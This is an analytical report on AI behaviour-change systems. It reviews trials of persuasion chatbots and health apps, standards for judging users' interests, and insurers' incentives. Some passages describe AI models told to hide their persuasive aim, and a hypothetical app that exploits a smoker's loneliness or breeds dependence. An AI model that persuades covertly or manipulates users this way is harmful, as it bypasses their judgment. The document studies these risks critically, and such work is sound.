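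The 24-minute figure comes from participants' own reports. Only 444 participants sent usable screenshots of their screen time, too few to measure the effect reliably. Reported and recorded times were correlated at 0.53, so heavy users generally reported heavy use. But people who had just promised a chatbot to cut back might still have underreported their use. The researchers found no sign that guessing the study's purpose inflated its effects on motivation or beliefs, but they did not report the same check for minutes of use.

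Most participants also wanted to change before the conversation began, with 82% using social media more than they considered ideal. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who are content with their habits.

### From attitudes to actions

Many studies of AI persuasion measure only what people say they believe or intend. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, leading AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models not to reveal this aim. To count as signing, a participant had to open a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

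The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with AI conversations on neutral topics. Participants in the first experiment also gave the campaigning organizations an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus.

The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most differed from those that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, although eight strategies are too few to rule out a real link. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

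The chatbot changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already had. It could therefore get supporters to act without changing their minds.

Signing a petition is quick and free, and these participants were paid for the conversation. Vaccinating a child takes more effort. Two trials of chatbots that promote the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancer, had nearly opposite results.

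The first study, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were, or might be, unvaccinated. Some spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. Others read official health leaflets for as long, and a third group got nothing. Compared with getting nothing, the leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, a standard chatbot by 0.48, and a chatbot with shorter, more conversational replies by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got nothing, though 45 days is a short time to arrange one.

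The second, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), randomized 180 middle school classes in China. For two weeks, parents of girls in half the classes could use a chatbot that drew on a database of official information to answer questions, including where to get the vaccine. Of 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of 1,377 parents who had only the usual local publicity. Half the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the comparison group. But parents' willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine changed no more in the chatbot group than in the comparison group.

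Most of the 7.1% were bookings that parents reported themselves. Official records showed 17 vaccinated girls in the chatbot group and one in the other. Many parents wanted a version of the vaccine that was expensive and scarce, with waits of six months or more. Coordinators also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and those reminders may explain part of the effect.

The chatbot in China may have succeeded because it helped willing parents with practical questions. About three-quarters of them already said they would vaccinate. The parents in the other trial rated their chance of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 on average, and a few minutes of argument raised that number but did not get more children vaccinated. The chatbot in China also had an easier comparison, since it was not tested against a good leaflet.

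A language model is not necessarily more persuasive than a human writer. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), 658 people divided a bonus among fundraising posts written by humans and by language models. The models' posts raised more money, but whether a model or a human wrote the post accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in donations that other factors left unexplained.

### Small effects on many people

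Older tools can have effects of similar size. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reanalyzes a Swedish trial in which a payment of 200 kronor, a little over $20, raised first-dose vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The trial's four other treatments changed it by −2.1 to +0.8 points.

The stronger case for AI is that it can reach people whom older methods miss. Participants in the diabetes trial started the app a median of 11 days after referral, compared with 26 days for human coaching, and the number of available coaches doesn't limit how many people can use an app. Suppose that human coaching costs $500 a person and an app costs $50, and that 10% of people improve because of the coaching and 5% because of the app. With $1 million, a health system could coach 2,000 people and help 200 of them, or give 20,000 people the app and help 1,000.

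But AI can cost more than it saves. In the dormitory study, Li and colleagues spent about $8 on AI to save about $2 worth of electricity and water for each student who received personal suggestions. At those prices, a program for a million students would lose about $6 million. The price of running a language model has fallen quickly, so a later version might pay for itself.

Effects measured in paid volunteers also shrink across a population when most people ignore the software. If 5% of those offered a petition chatbot agreed to talk, and it affected them as it did participants in the first petition experiment, signing would rise by about 0.6 points among everyone offered it. That would still add 64,000 signatures if ten million people were offered it. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit AI persuasion more than the choice of technique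 does. An operator whose app people already open every day has a large advantage in getting them to engage.

Harm grows with scale in the same way. If a coaching app led to a serious injury for one user in a thousand, ten million users would suffer 10,000 serious injuries. A trial with 183 people using the app would most likely record none.

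## What would it mean for a system to serve the user's own interests?

A behavior-change system serves a user's own interests when it helps her get what she would want if she were well informed and had time to think. She, rather than the operator, is the judge of that. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can apply this standard. The main alternative standards are what people choose at the moment, the goals they have stated, and what is good for them whether they want it or not.

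These standards can lead to different instructions for the same software. Suppose Rosa, who smokes a pack a day, installs a quitting app on Monday and tells it she wants to stop. On Friday, after a bad week at work, the app asks about her cravings and she types, "Leave me alone." Should it send her anything else that evening?

### Four standards for one smoker

If her current choice decides the matter, the app goes silent. This standard is easy to apply, and it keeps the operator from claiming to know better than she does. But choices also depend on circumstances that have little to do with a person's interests. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when most people are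 hungrier, than after lunch, regardless of when the snack would be delivered. A system that decides when to ask users what they want can therefore influence their answers.

If Rosa's stated goal decides, the app keeps helping her toward the goal she set on Monday. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares this kind of help to a GPS device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. In one of its examples, Luke, a heart patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets, is glad to get text messages from his doctor. Rosa's case is harder because "leave me alone" is also a statement of what she wants. The two statements may not conflict, since she can want to quit without wanting to hear about it tonight. But her goal alone does not show how much pestering she agreed to.

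The third standard is informed and reflective preference. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* aimed to make people "better off, as judged by themselves," and described bad decisions as ones people would not make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Applying this to Rosa means imagining her without a craving and aware of her cancer risk, how unpleasant withdrawal can be and how well nicotine patches work. This Rosa could say whether she wants to quit and how she wants the app to treat her on a bad evening. Because the operator can't ask this imagined Rosa, it has to guess what she would say, and it may guess in its own favor.

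Under an objective standard, health, long life and friendship are good for Rosa whatever she thinks of them. The app should keep writing on Friday if its messages improve her chance of quitting enough to outweigh the annoyance. A clear advantage of this standard is that an app could not succeed by making her content to smoke. But someone has to decide what is good for people and how much each good counts. *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) describes a man who loves sweets, knows they make him gain weight and thinks they are worth the extra weight. A health agency might diagnose a lack of self-control, even though his short-term and long-term preferences agree.

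### Is there a reflective self to consult?

The reflective standard assumes that Rosa would reach a settled answer if she thought clearly. Infante and colleagues doubt that such an answer always exists. They argue that the standard treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, so that a planner only has to remove the errors to find out what the inner chooser wants. They object that economists who rely on this picture never explain how the inner chooser reasons.

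They illustrate the problem with Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is displayed more prominently, cream cake or fruit. An imaginary man called SuperReasoner shares Joe's tastes but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he has no formula for how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he can take the more prominent food without making a mistake. Correcting all of Joe's errors would therefore not reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

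The objection applies less to Rosa than to Joe. Infante and colleagues concede that a model of the mind as two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, accepts Thaler and Sunstein's standard for people who acknowledge a problem with self-control, but doubts there are many such people.

Sunstein replied with a survey of about 200 people, in which 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue. Sugden answered that the question was easy to agree with because it covered every part of life, and that its opening words, "Many people believe," were themselves a nudge. He proposed counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is one account in 900 each week, or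 about 6% in a year if nobody used the button twice. Neither number shows how common the problem is, because the survey includes people with trivial regrets and the panic-button count leaves out people who cannot bring themselves to press it.

The two also disagree about people with no settled preference. Sunstein imagines Thomas, a seriously ill man whose doctor can lead him to accept or refuse an operation by stressing what he might otherwise lose. Thomas would be content with either decision, so the doctor cannot use his contentment to choose which advice to give. Sunstein concedes this, and suggests studying Thomas's welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually choose. The standard still rules out results Thomas would dislike. Sugden thinks even the contentment may not last, because Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before the operation and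 wish he had chosen differently.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) defends the idea of correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose Rosa wants to see her grandchildren grow up, believes that smoking makes this less likely and intends to keep smoking. A friend could point out the conflict without imagining a wiser Rosa inside her. But the conflict does not show which of the three attitudes she should give up.

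Thinking further ahead does not by itself make Monday's Rosa the real one, either. Reijula and Hertwig mention misers and people with anorexia, whose self-control can harm them.

The objection by Infante and colleagues is strongest against an operator that wants to turn reflective preference into a single number for software to maximize. It is weaker against one that uses reflective preference as a check. An operator can ask Rosa the same question on different days, when she is in different moods, and with different wording. If her answers agree, the operator has good reason to act on them. If they keep changing, it should leave the choice to her rather than invent a preference for her.

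### What people would pay to get a nudge, or to avoid it

Economists can also measure interests by finding out how much money someone would give up to receive or avoid a message. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this for home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save. At the time, the software company Opower was mailing them to about 15 million households in nine countries.

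The experiment covered 19,929 households in New York State, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. Opower sent up to four letters to a randomly chosen half of them during the winter of 2014–15. The last letter came with a survey about the following winter. One question offered either four more letters and a $9 check, or a $10 check and no letters. Anyone who chose the letters valued them at $1 or more. Other questions let people give up money to avoid the letters. The utility then sent checks and letters according to the answers, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

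Households would pay about $2.80 on average for a second winter of letters, and one in five would pay at least $9. But 34% preferred not to get the letters even for free. Reminding people of the comparison with their neighbors lowered the average amount they would pay by $0.69. Heavier energy users were more likely to say the letters made them feel guilty or pressured.

People saved gas partly by spending money on insulation, taking time to adjust the thermostat or living in colder rooms. Allcott and Kessler inferred these costs from the gap between the savings on gas bills and what people would pay for the letters. If a household saves $5 on gas because of the letters but would pay only $3 for them, the saving must have cost it about $2 in money, time, comfort or guilt. J-PAL reports that these costs averaged about $2.10 per household. After subtracting them, the researchers estimated that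 the letters made society better off by $0.77 per household. Ignoring the costs would have made the benefit look almost four times as large, an error that could amount to $620 million across all such programs up to January 2017. The researchers also estimated that choosing recipients by their predicted gains would double the benefit.

These households had lived with the letters for a winter, so they knew what they were putting a price on. The method is less reliable when people have no such experience. A poor person may also offer less than a rich one for the same benefit. The wording of the question can also change the answer greatly. In a coffee mug experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who already had a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Software can raise the price people name too, as a chatbot did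 for the app blocker in the social media study by Chopra and colleagues. An operator that judged its app by this measure could improve its results by having the app promote itself.

### A program that works and leaves people worse off

A walking app sends ten people evening reminders for a month and ranks them on a leaderboard. Afterward, each person says how much another month would be worth to them, taking into account better health, lost time and annoyance. A negative value is the amount someone would pay to avoid another month. The numbers are invented.

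| People | Effect on walking | Value to each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 who had wanted a reminder | Walk more | +$12 | +$24 |
| 4 who felt ashamed of their rank | Walk more | −$5 | −$20 |
| 3 who ignored the messages but disliked them | None | −$3 | −$9 |
| 1 who hardly noticed | None | $0 | $0 |
| **All 10** | **6 walk more** | | **−$5** |

The ten users would together pay $5 to have this program removed, even though six of them walk more and researchers who counted steps would call it a success. Offering the app only to the two who wanted it would produce a gain of $24.

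A positive total would not show that the program serves its users' interests either. If those two people valued the program at $20 each, the total would rise to +$11, but seven of the ten would still want it to end. The average value of the energy letters was also positive, but a third of households would rather not have received them.

The four ashamed walkers may be wrong about their own interests, since walking might do them more good than they realize. An operator that says so is relying on the objective standard, and it needs evidence that the gain in health outweighs the shame. A program can also be worthwhile because it benefits other people. Using less gas reduces pollution, which may justify sending a letter that its recipient dislikes, but the operator should not then describe the letter as a service to the recipient.

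Messages that change behavior equally can have opposite effects on welfare. Allcott and Kessler cite the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that many nudges are "emotional taxes," which make people feel worse without raising revenue. Suppose Rosa smokes twenty cigarettes a day and doesn't know that her insurance covers nicotine patches. Telling her about the coverage might cut her smoking by five cigarettes a day and leave her better off. Telling her every morning that she is letting her children down might also cut it by five, but make her miserable about the fifteen she still smokes.

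### When help becomes manipulation

Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgment or exploiting its weaknesses. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, contrast it with rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own evaluations. They use "shaping" to mean steering people through flaws in how they decide. This concept captures what is wrong with many tricks, but it also covers automatic enrollment in a workplace savings plan, which relies on employees' inertia and which many of them welcome.

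Another test is whether the method would still work, and the person would still accept it, if she knew about it. Reijula and Hertwig looked at 14 studies of nudges that changed where food was placed. The researchers in all 14 studies did not tell participants what they had changed or why it might affect their choices. The public can challenge a cigarette tax more easily than a hidden nudge because everyone can see the tax.

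Rosa's app could handle Friday by asking whether she would like a breathing exercise or a quiet evening, which leaves the decision to her. Or it could learn that she gives in to suggestions when she is lonely, wait until her daughter has not called for two days, and then write that her family is losing patience. That message exploits her loneliness, and it would probably fail if the app explained its timing.

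A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette pack is a harder case. Sunstein imagines Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. Ted can't bear the graphic images, so he quits and is glad he did. The images rely on fear and disgust, but the danger is real and their purpose is obvious. That makes them more defensible than a false or secret appeal to the same fear, although smokers who don't quit also have to put up with them.

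The app could be manipulating Rosa even if she consented. She may have agreed to "personalized support" on Monday without knowing that this included tracking her loneliness. The app may also have timed its request for when she was most likely to agree.

The user's satisfaction doesn't settle whether a system serves her interests either, because the system may have produced that satisfaction. In another of Sunstein's examples, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria. She then eats salad and likes it. Sunstein thinks her later approval is relevant but is uncomfortable relying on it, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, when the defeated hero loves Big Brother. Software that learns from ratings can also shape the preferences behind those ratings without anyone intending it.

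Manipulation can also build up slowly. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot with a caring manner can do harm over the course of a relationship even if each reply is warm and appropriate. A system designed to comfort people may make them more dependent or shape their decisions without their noticing. Rosa might talk to her app every evening, give it top ratings and gradually stop calling her friends. The paper also warns against the opposite error, in which an operator labels a user as fragile and uses that label to justify overriding her own account of what she needs.

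A user's approval of an app would be better evidence that it serves her interests if she still approved after learning how it worked and spending a few weeks without it. Even then, she might accept a method from her doctor that she would resent from her employer.

### Teaching skills and letting people write their own prompts

A system can avoid some of these problems by making people better at managing without it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges from boosts, which strengthen people's ability to make their own choices. They compare two ways to increase retirement savings. Under a nudge, Save More Tomorrow, employees agree now to save more each time they get a raise. The plan works because giving up future income feels easy and few people bother to opt out later. A boost might instead teach simple rules for handling money and show people pictures of themselves in old age,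 so that they feel closer to their future selves.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling a nudge from a boost by ending the program. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behavior and more likely a boost if the new behavior lasts, although a repeated nudge can also build a habit. Skills can last for some time. In one study they cite, people learned to turn probabilities into counts, such as three people in a hundred, and did just as well on a test 15 weeks later. Quitting smoking is much harder than solving such problems. The researchers do not claim that boosts generally work better than nudges.

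For Rosa, a boost might mean learning which situations set off her cravings and planning what to do in each. She would have to take part knowingly, which makes secret influence harder. But it would also take energy, and on Friday she has none. An operator that earns money from daily use also has a reason to avoid boosts, because a user who has learned the skill may stop opening the app. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) nevertheless urge a shift toward boosts in efforts to change behavior.

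Reijula and Hertwig propose self-nudging, in which people use the methods of nudging on themselves. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it hardens, and use the time it takes to soften to reconsider. Others leave their phone in the glove compartment while driving or turn its screen gray. Reijula and Hertwig's model is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing and had his crew tie him to the mast beforehand.

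AI could carry out much more detailed plans of this kind, especially as an agent that the user controls. On Monday, Rosa might plan for a bad evening by telling the app that whenever she types "leave me alone", it should stay quiet for 12 hours and then suggest a call to her sister. If she typed those words on Friday, the app would follow the plan she had made. She should always be able to silence the app immediately, but she could also arrange that if she decides to delete the whole plan, the deletion takes effect the next morning, when the craving may have passed.

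Reijula and Hertwig offer their examples as untested illustrations. They acknowledge that self-nudging takes effort and that constant self-management could make life rigid and joyless, although they think too little self-control causes more suffering than too much. Self-nudging protects Rosa less if the operator writes the list of plans she can choose from. If the app recommends six messages a day and she accepts without looking further, the operator has still made most of the decisions.

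## Should insurers run them?

Insurers are well placed to run behavior-change systems that pay off within a year or two, such as those that help people who are ill. They have less reason to help members build habits that prevent disease decades later, because an American health insurer may lose a fifth of its members each year. They can also profit by attracting healthy people rather than improving anyone's health.

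### Why insurers want healthier members

Discovery, a South African insurance group, runs Vitality, a program that rewards people for exercise, healthy food and health checks. Discovery's chief executive, Adrian Gore, makes the case for insurers as operators in *How AI-powered solutions enable preventive health at scale*, calling them "one of the only actors that can monetize improvements in health." When members exercise more, they file fewer claims, and the insurer can spend part of the extra profit on rewards that keep them exercising.

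The argument for having insurers run these systems has some force. An insurer that pays for heart attacks loses money each time a member has one, while a gym earns the same fee from a member who never comes. Insurers also know from their claims records who has missed a cancer screening, and they can influence the care people get. *The Role of Insurers in Health Care Spending and Production* (Handel, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) found that insurers in Utah that increased their members' use of medicines also reduced other medical costs.

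Gore's evidence that exercise will produce the savings is weaker. In Discovery's data on more than 500,000 people, those aged 45 to 65 who went from no exercise to a medium level had a 38% lower risk of death, and those who reached a high level had a 58% lower one. Gore treats this as proof of cause and effect, but some of the difference probably existed before anyone changed their habits, because a person with undiagnosed heart failure is both less likely to take up running and more likely to die.

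### What turnover does to the savings

Even if prevention works, the insurer that pays for it may not receive the savings. To estimate what a program is worth to an insurer, multiply each year's savings by the chance that the member is still enrolled, reduce later amounts because money now is worth more than money later, and add up the years:

value = Σ *S*<sub>t</sub> × *p*<sub>t</sub> / (1 + *d*)<sup>t</sup>

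Here *S*<sub>t</sub> is the saving in year *t*, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the chance the member is still enrolled, and *d* is the discount rate. If an insurer keeps 80% of its members each year, *p*<sub>t</sub> is 0.8<sup>t</sup>, or 51% after three years.

Suppose a coaching program costs $300 per person now and saves $100 a year in medical bills from year 3 through year 10. The discount rate is 3%.

| Payer | Members kept each year | Value of savings today | Gain or loss after the $300 cost |
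|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong payer | 100% | $662 | +$362 |
| Typical commercial insurer | 80% | $182 | −$118 |
| Insurer on an American marketplace | 53% | $28 | −$272 |

Both insurers would lose money on the program, even though it is a good investment for society. An insurer would have to keep about 88% of its members each year to break even. How soon the savings arrive matters more to an insurer than how large they are. If the $300 instead paid for phone calls to patients just out of hospital, and saved $400 within a year, those savings would be worth about $311 to the insurer that keeps 80% of its members, enough to cover the cost.

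The 53% figure comes from *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023), a study of the marketplaces where Americans without employer or government coverage buy insurance. People leave an insurer when they switch to another, find a job with health benefits or become eligible for a public program. *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California’s Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees* (Wolf, Slosar and Menashe, 2022) found that half of enrollees in California's marketplace stayed 14 months or less.

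Insurers seem to invest less in preventive care when they expect members to leave. Herring (2010), in *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover*, compared local American markets where job changes caused different amounts of turnover. People in high-turnover markets used less preventive care than people elsewhere but as much acute care, which suggests that they did not simply avoid doctors.

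Li estimated the effect by using national hiring trends to isolate changes in turnover that insurers had not caused. Hiring affects turnover because people who find jobs tend to leave the marketplace. When turnover rose by one percentage point, insurers spent $5.31 less per enrollee on prevention, and use of preventive services fell by 0.78 points. These services were mostly vaccinations, cancer screenings and treatment for existing conditions. Insurers may treat a walking coach differently, but its benefits also take time to appear.

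### Do the members come back?

An insurer can still benefit from a former member's better health if that person returns. *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* (Fang, Frean and colleagues, 2022) followed about three million members of Anthem, one of the largest American insurers. Each year 21.5% left, but about a third of those who left returned within five years and nearly half within ten. One of the researchers worked at Anthem.

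After five years, 25% of members had stayed enrolled without a break, and 35% were enrolled when those who left and returned are included. The insurer in the table with 80% annual retention would have 33% of its members left after five years, so its retention rate already roughly accounts for people who return.

Members who leave and later return add to the insurer's savings, but not enough to cover the $300 program. If members left at a steady rate and 25% were still enrolled after five years, the savings would be worth about $138. If 35% were still enrolled, the savings would be worth $195. Even if enrollment then stayed at 35% until year ten, the total would be about $256.

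People are also least likely to return at the age when disease becomes most expensive. Only 11% of people aged 64 and over who left a group plan returned within five years. Most Americans move to Medicare, the federal program for older people, at 65. Anthem and other insurers sell private Medicare plans, but much of the money saved by helping a 58-year-old exercise still goes to the government or a competitor.

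If insurers faced less competition, more members would stay with them, but premiums could rise. Li modeled replacing two competing insurers in Utah's marketplace with one. Spending on prevention rose from $106 per member to more than $300, and average medical costs fell by 2.7% to 6.5%. But the monopolist raised its markups by 11 to 17 percentage points. The change in premiums ranged from a 2.9% decrease to a 26.5% increase, depending on the assumptions. A monopoly would be a risky way to get more coaching, especially since *Competition in Health Insurance Markets* (Gaynor and Starc, 2026) concludes that mergers among insurers have raised premiums.

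A rule that every insurer must spend a minimum amount on prevention did better in the model. Each insurer loses some members it has helped but gains members its competitors have helped. With a minimum of up to $190 per member, medical costs and premiums fell while insurers' profits rose. A law essay, *An Insurance Structure to Encourage Investment in Preventative Health Care*, proposes instead that a person's new insurer compensate the old one for illness the old one prevented, which would require estimating what that illness would have cost.

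### Who gains from a longer life?

Health insurers gain when members need less treatment, whether or not those members live longer. A member who avoids a stroke at 60 may need a hip replacement at 80, but another payer usually covers the bill by then.

Life insurers benefit more directly from longer lives. Suppose a company will pay $100,000 when a customer dies, and better health delays the death by five years, from 20 years from now to 25. At a 3% discount rate, the delay reduces the cost of that payment by about $7,600 in today's money, and the company may collect five more years of premiums. Life policies can also last for decades, which makes slow improvements in health more valuable to the company, although it has no financial reason to prevent a death at 75 if the policy expires at 65.

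Annuity insurers have the opposite interest, because they pay a retired person an income for life and every additional year costs them money. If the same customer had an annuity of $10,000 a year, those five extra years would cost the company about $25,400 in today's money. That company should not run the customer's health coach. Gore's claim that insurers profit from longer, healthier lives is therefore true of life insurers, partly true of health insurers and false of annuity insurers. Some financial groups sell all three products, and their customers would need to know which division sets the coach's objective.

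### Does Vitality make people healthier?

There is more evidence for Vitality than for most insurers' programs, though much of it comes from comparing people who chose to take part with people who did not. Members earn points for activities such as workouts and screenings. The points raise their status and bring rewards, which in Britain include discounts on gym membership, flights and hotels, as *The impact of short-term incentives on physical activity* describes.

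One reward is an Apple Watch. Members receive it at the start, then make monthly payments that depend on how active they were that month. Discovery commissioned RAND Europe's 2018 study of the offer, *Assessing the role of incentives in promoting physical activity*, which used data on 422,643 members in Britain, the United States and South Africa. People who took the watch recorded 34% more active days than those with only Vitality's standard rewards, or 4.8 more days a month.

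The researchers did not assign the watches at random. Someone who has just decided to train for a race has a good reason to want one and might have exercised more anyway. A watch may also record walks that a phone left on a table would miss. Inactive members with obesity had the largest percentage increases, but they were less likely to accept the offer. A program can therefore work well for the people who need it most but mainly enroll others.

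A follow-up in Britain tracked members through September 2022. *The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023) reports 40% more active days with the first watch, 13% with the second and 11% with the third. The increase after the first watch seemed to last after the payments ended. Following people over time is better than making a single comparison, but it still cannot separate the effect of the watch from the effect of a decision to get fit made at the same time.

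### The 4% and 180% figures

In November 2025, Discovery's Vitality and Google announced Vitality AI, which combines Google's Gemini models with Vitality's health data. The data cover more than 2,800 characteristics, including a person's "propensity for incentives." The system recommends actions such as getting a screening or walking more, and can choose incentives to suit each person. According to Google Cloud's *Vitality and Google Partner to Bring AI Powered Health Solutions to Millions* (2025), the goals are longer lives and lower health costs, and the companies also expect more engagement and better loss ratios (the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims).

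Vitality AI reached the American market in September 2026. *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data* (Randall, 2026) reports that, according to Vitality, engaged clients had 4% lower claims costs and a 180% return on their investment. Those figures come from claims between 2018 and 2022, before members began to receive Vitality AI's recommendations in June 2025.

For this calculation, Vitality (2024) studied about 40,000 members from five employers. It matched highly engaged members with less engaged ones of similar age, sex, location and number of chronic conditions, and found that the highly engaged members cost $462 less per year. Spread across all registered members, the difference came to 4% of claims. Actuaries at Arbital Health, an outside firm, reviewed the method and found it reasonable and in line with industry practice.

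Matching removes only the differences analysts measured. A woman who never opens the app because she cares for a disabled parent may have higher bills than her match for reasons unrelated to Vitality. Illness can also cause low engagement. Someone who starts chemotherapy is likely to stop logging workouts just as her bills rise. Randomized trials of workplace wellness programs have shown this kind of selection bias.

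The comparison can show that engaged members cost less, which helps an insurer predict its bills, but not how much they would have cost without the program. Selection bias may make the savings look too large. Vitality points out that the comparison may also understate them, because less engaged members may have benefited too. Without random assignment, nobody can tell which error is larger. If the 180% figure means $1.80 saved per dollar spent, clients would lose money once selection bias explained more than about 44% of the difference.

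The choice of employers also favors the program. Vitality selected five large clients that were in their seventh to tenth years with the program by 2022, which leaves out any employer that canceled early because it saw no savings. The analysis also excluded prescription drug costs, which may rise when screening finds more disease.

The newer results for the AI product have similar problems. Randall reports that more than 210,000 people have received an AI recommendation and that 54% completed at least one. Members of a personalized steps program went from about 4,900 steps a day to 6,900, but that result excludes people who quit early. It covers roughly 1,500 people who took part for at least five weeks, and there was no comparison group. People who received personalized recommendations were also 1.4 times as likely to get a colorectal cancer screening. Screening is more closely tied to health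 than opening an app is, and a randomized trial could fairly easily test whether the recommendations increase it.

### A randomized trial of easier goals

A trial with a different design is a reason to doubt results based on goals. Researchers working with a British private health insurer tested personalized step targets on members who had recorded little activity. They originally planned for 20,200 participants, but the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, which they updated with results in February 2026, lists 714 randomized participants.

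Everyone could earn a £5 voucher each week by collecting 12 points. The comparison group earned points on the insurer's standard schedule. The other groups started with lower step requirements, which rose as participants succeeded and fell after two failed weeks. Most people in these groups could also earn £15 for meeting the goal in all six weeks.

The participants with personalized targets and the bonus met more of their weekly goals than the comparison group but showed no detectable increase in steps. Their goals were easier, so they could collect more vouchers without walking farther. An operator that chose "weekly goals met" as its objective would have counted this as a success.

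The trial does not rule out a benefit. It lasted only six weeks, many step records were missing, and the amount missing differed between groups. The software adjusted the targets by fixed rules, so a learning system might do better.

### Cigna looks for faster savings

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses AI in a way that fits the turnover calculation better. Its software predicts which customers will soon need help with conditions such as cancer, heart disease or a high-risk pregnancy, and nurses and other clinicians then contact them. Cigna Healthcare (2026) announced in July that an expansion would reach 20% more of these customers, save an average of $2,000 a year per participant, and save $200 million over three years. At $2,000 each, saving $200 million in that time would require about 33,000 participants a year.

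Preventing a hospital stay can save an insurer thousands of dollars before the patient changes insurers. The patient usually wants to avoid the stay too, so their interests are closer than in a step-count contest. People at high risk may gain more from a nurse's call than healthy members gain from another reminder to walk.

The savings are Cigna's own projection. The company also reports 42% fewer avoidable hospital stays among customers who engage early, but people who answer a nurse's call may differ from those who ignore it. People the software selects during an unusually expensive period will also often cost less the next year without any help. Cigna could measure the effect of the calls by randomly choosing which of two similar customers to call first.

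The case for insurers depends partly on who keeps the savings. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer to administer the plan. The employer then receives most of the savings, and the insurer gains mainly by keeping the contract.

### Attracting healthy people instead

An insurer can also lower its costs by changing who its members are. Suppose it charges everyone $6,500 a year and its average member costs $6,000. A free fitness watch attracts 1,000 runners from a competitor, and each costs $4,500. Before the cost of the watches, the insurer makes $2 million a year on the runners, compared with $500,000 on 1,000 average members. Nobody has become healthier, and the competitor's remaining members cost more on average.

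Insurers' motive to attract people who cost less to insure can affect what a behavior-change system offers. A step contest appeals to people who already walk a lot, while an excellent diabetes coach appeals to people with diabetes, who cost more to insure. Using a theoretical model, Chan (2026) concludes in *Risk Design* that to avoid attracting high-risk people, competing plans may weaken prevention that these people value more than others do. Insurers could therefore compete on fitness rewards while neglecting the coaching that sick people want most.

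Vitality's pitch to insurers, *What if your health plan members had a best friend*, promises that healthier behavior and "members who stay" will increase customer lifetime value, the total profit an insurer expects from a customer. Keeping members longer can benefit them because it gives the insurer a longer-term interest in their health, but it becomes harmful if the insurer tries to keep only those who cost little to cover. Vitality also promotes members' status levels as a tool for "risk segmentation," or sorting people by expected cost.

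### When the coach's data affect the price

Some insurers already use activity data to set prices. Computer Weekly reports that members with higher status in Vitality's British program can pay less when they renew or have a lower excess, the part of a claim that the customer covers. The Australian life insurer MLC offered up to 10% off premiums to customers who met targets for steps, sleep and heart rate, according to *A Review of Activity Trackers for Senior Citizens* (2017).

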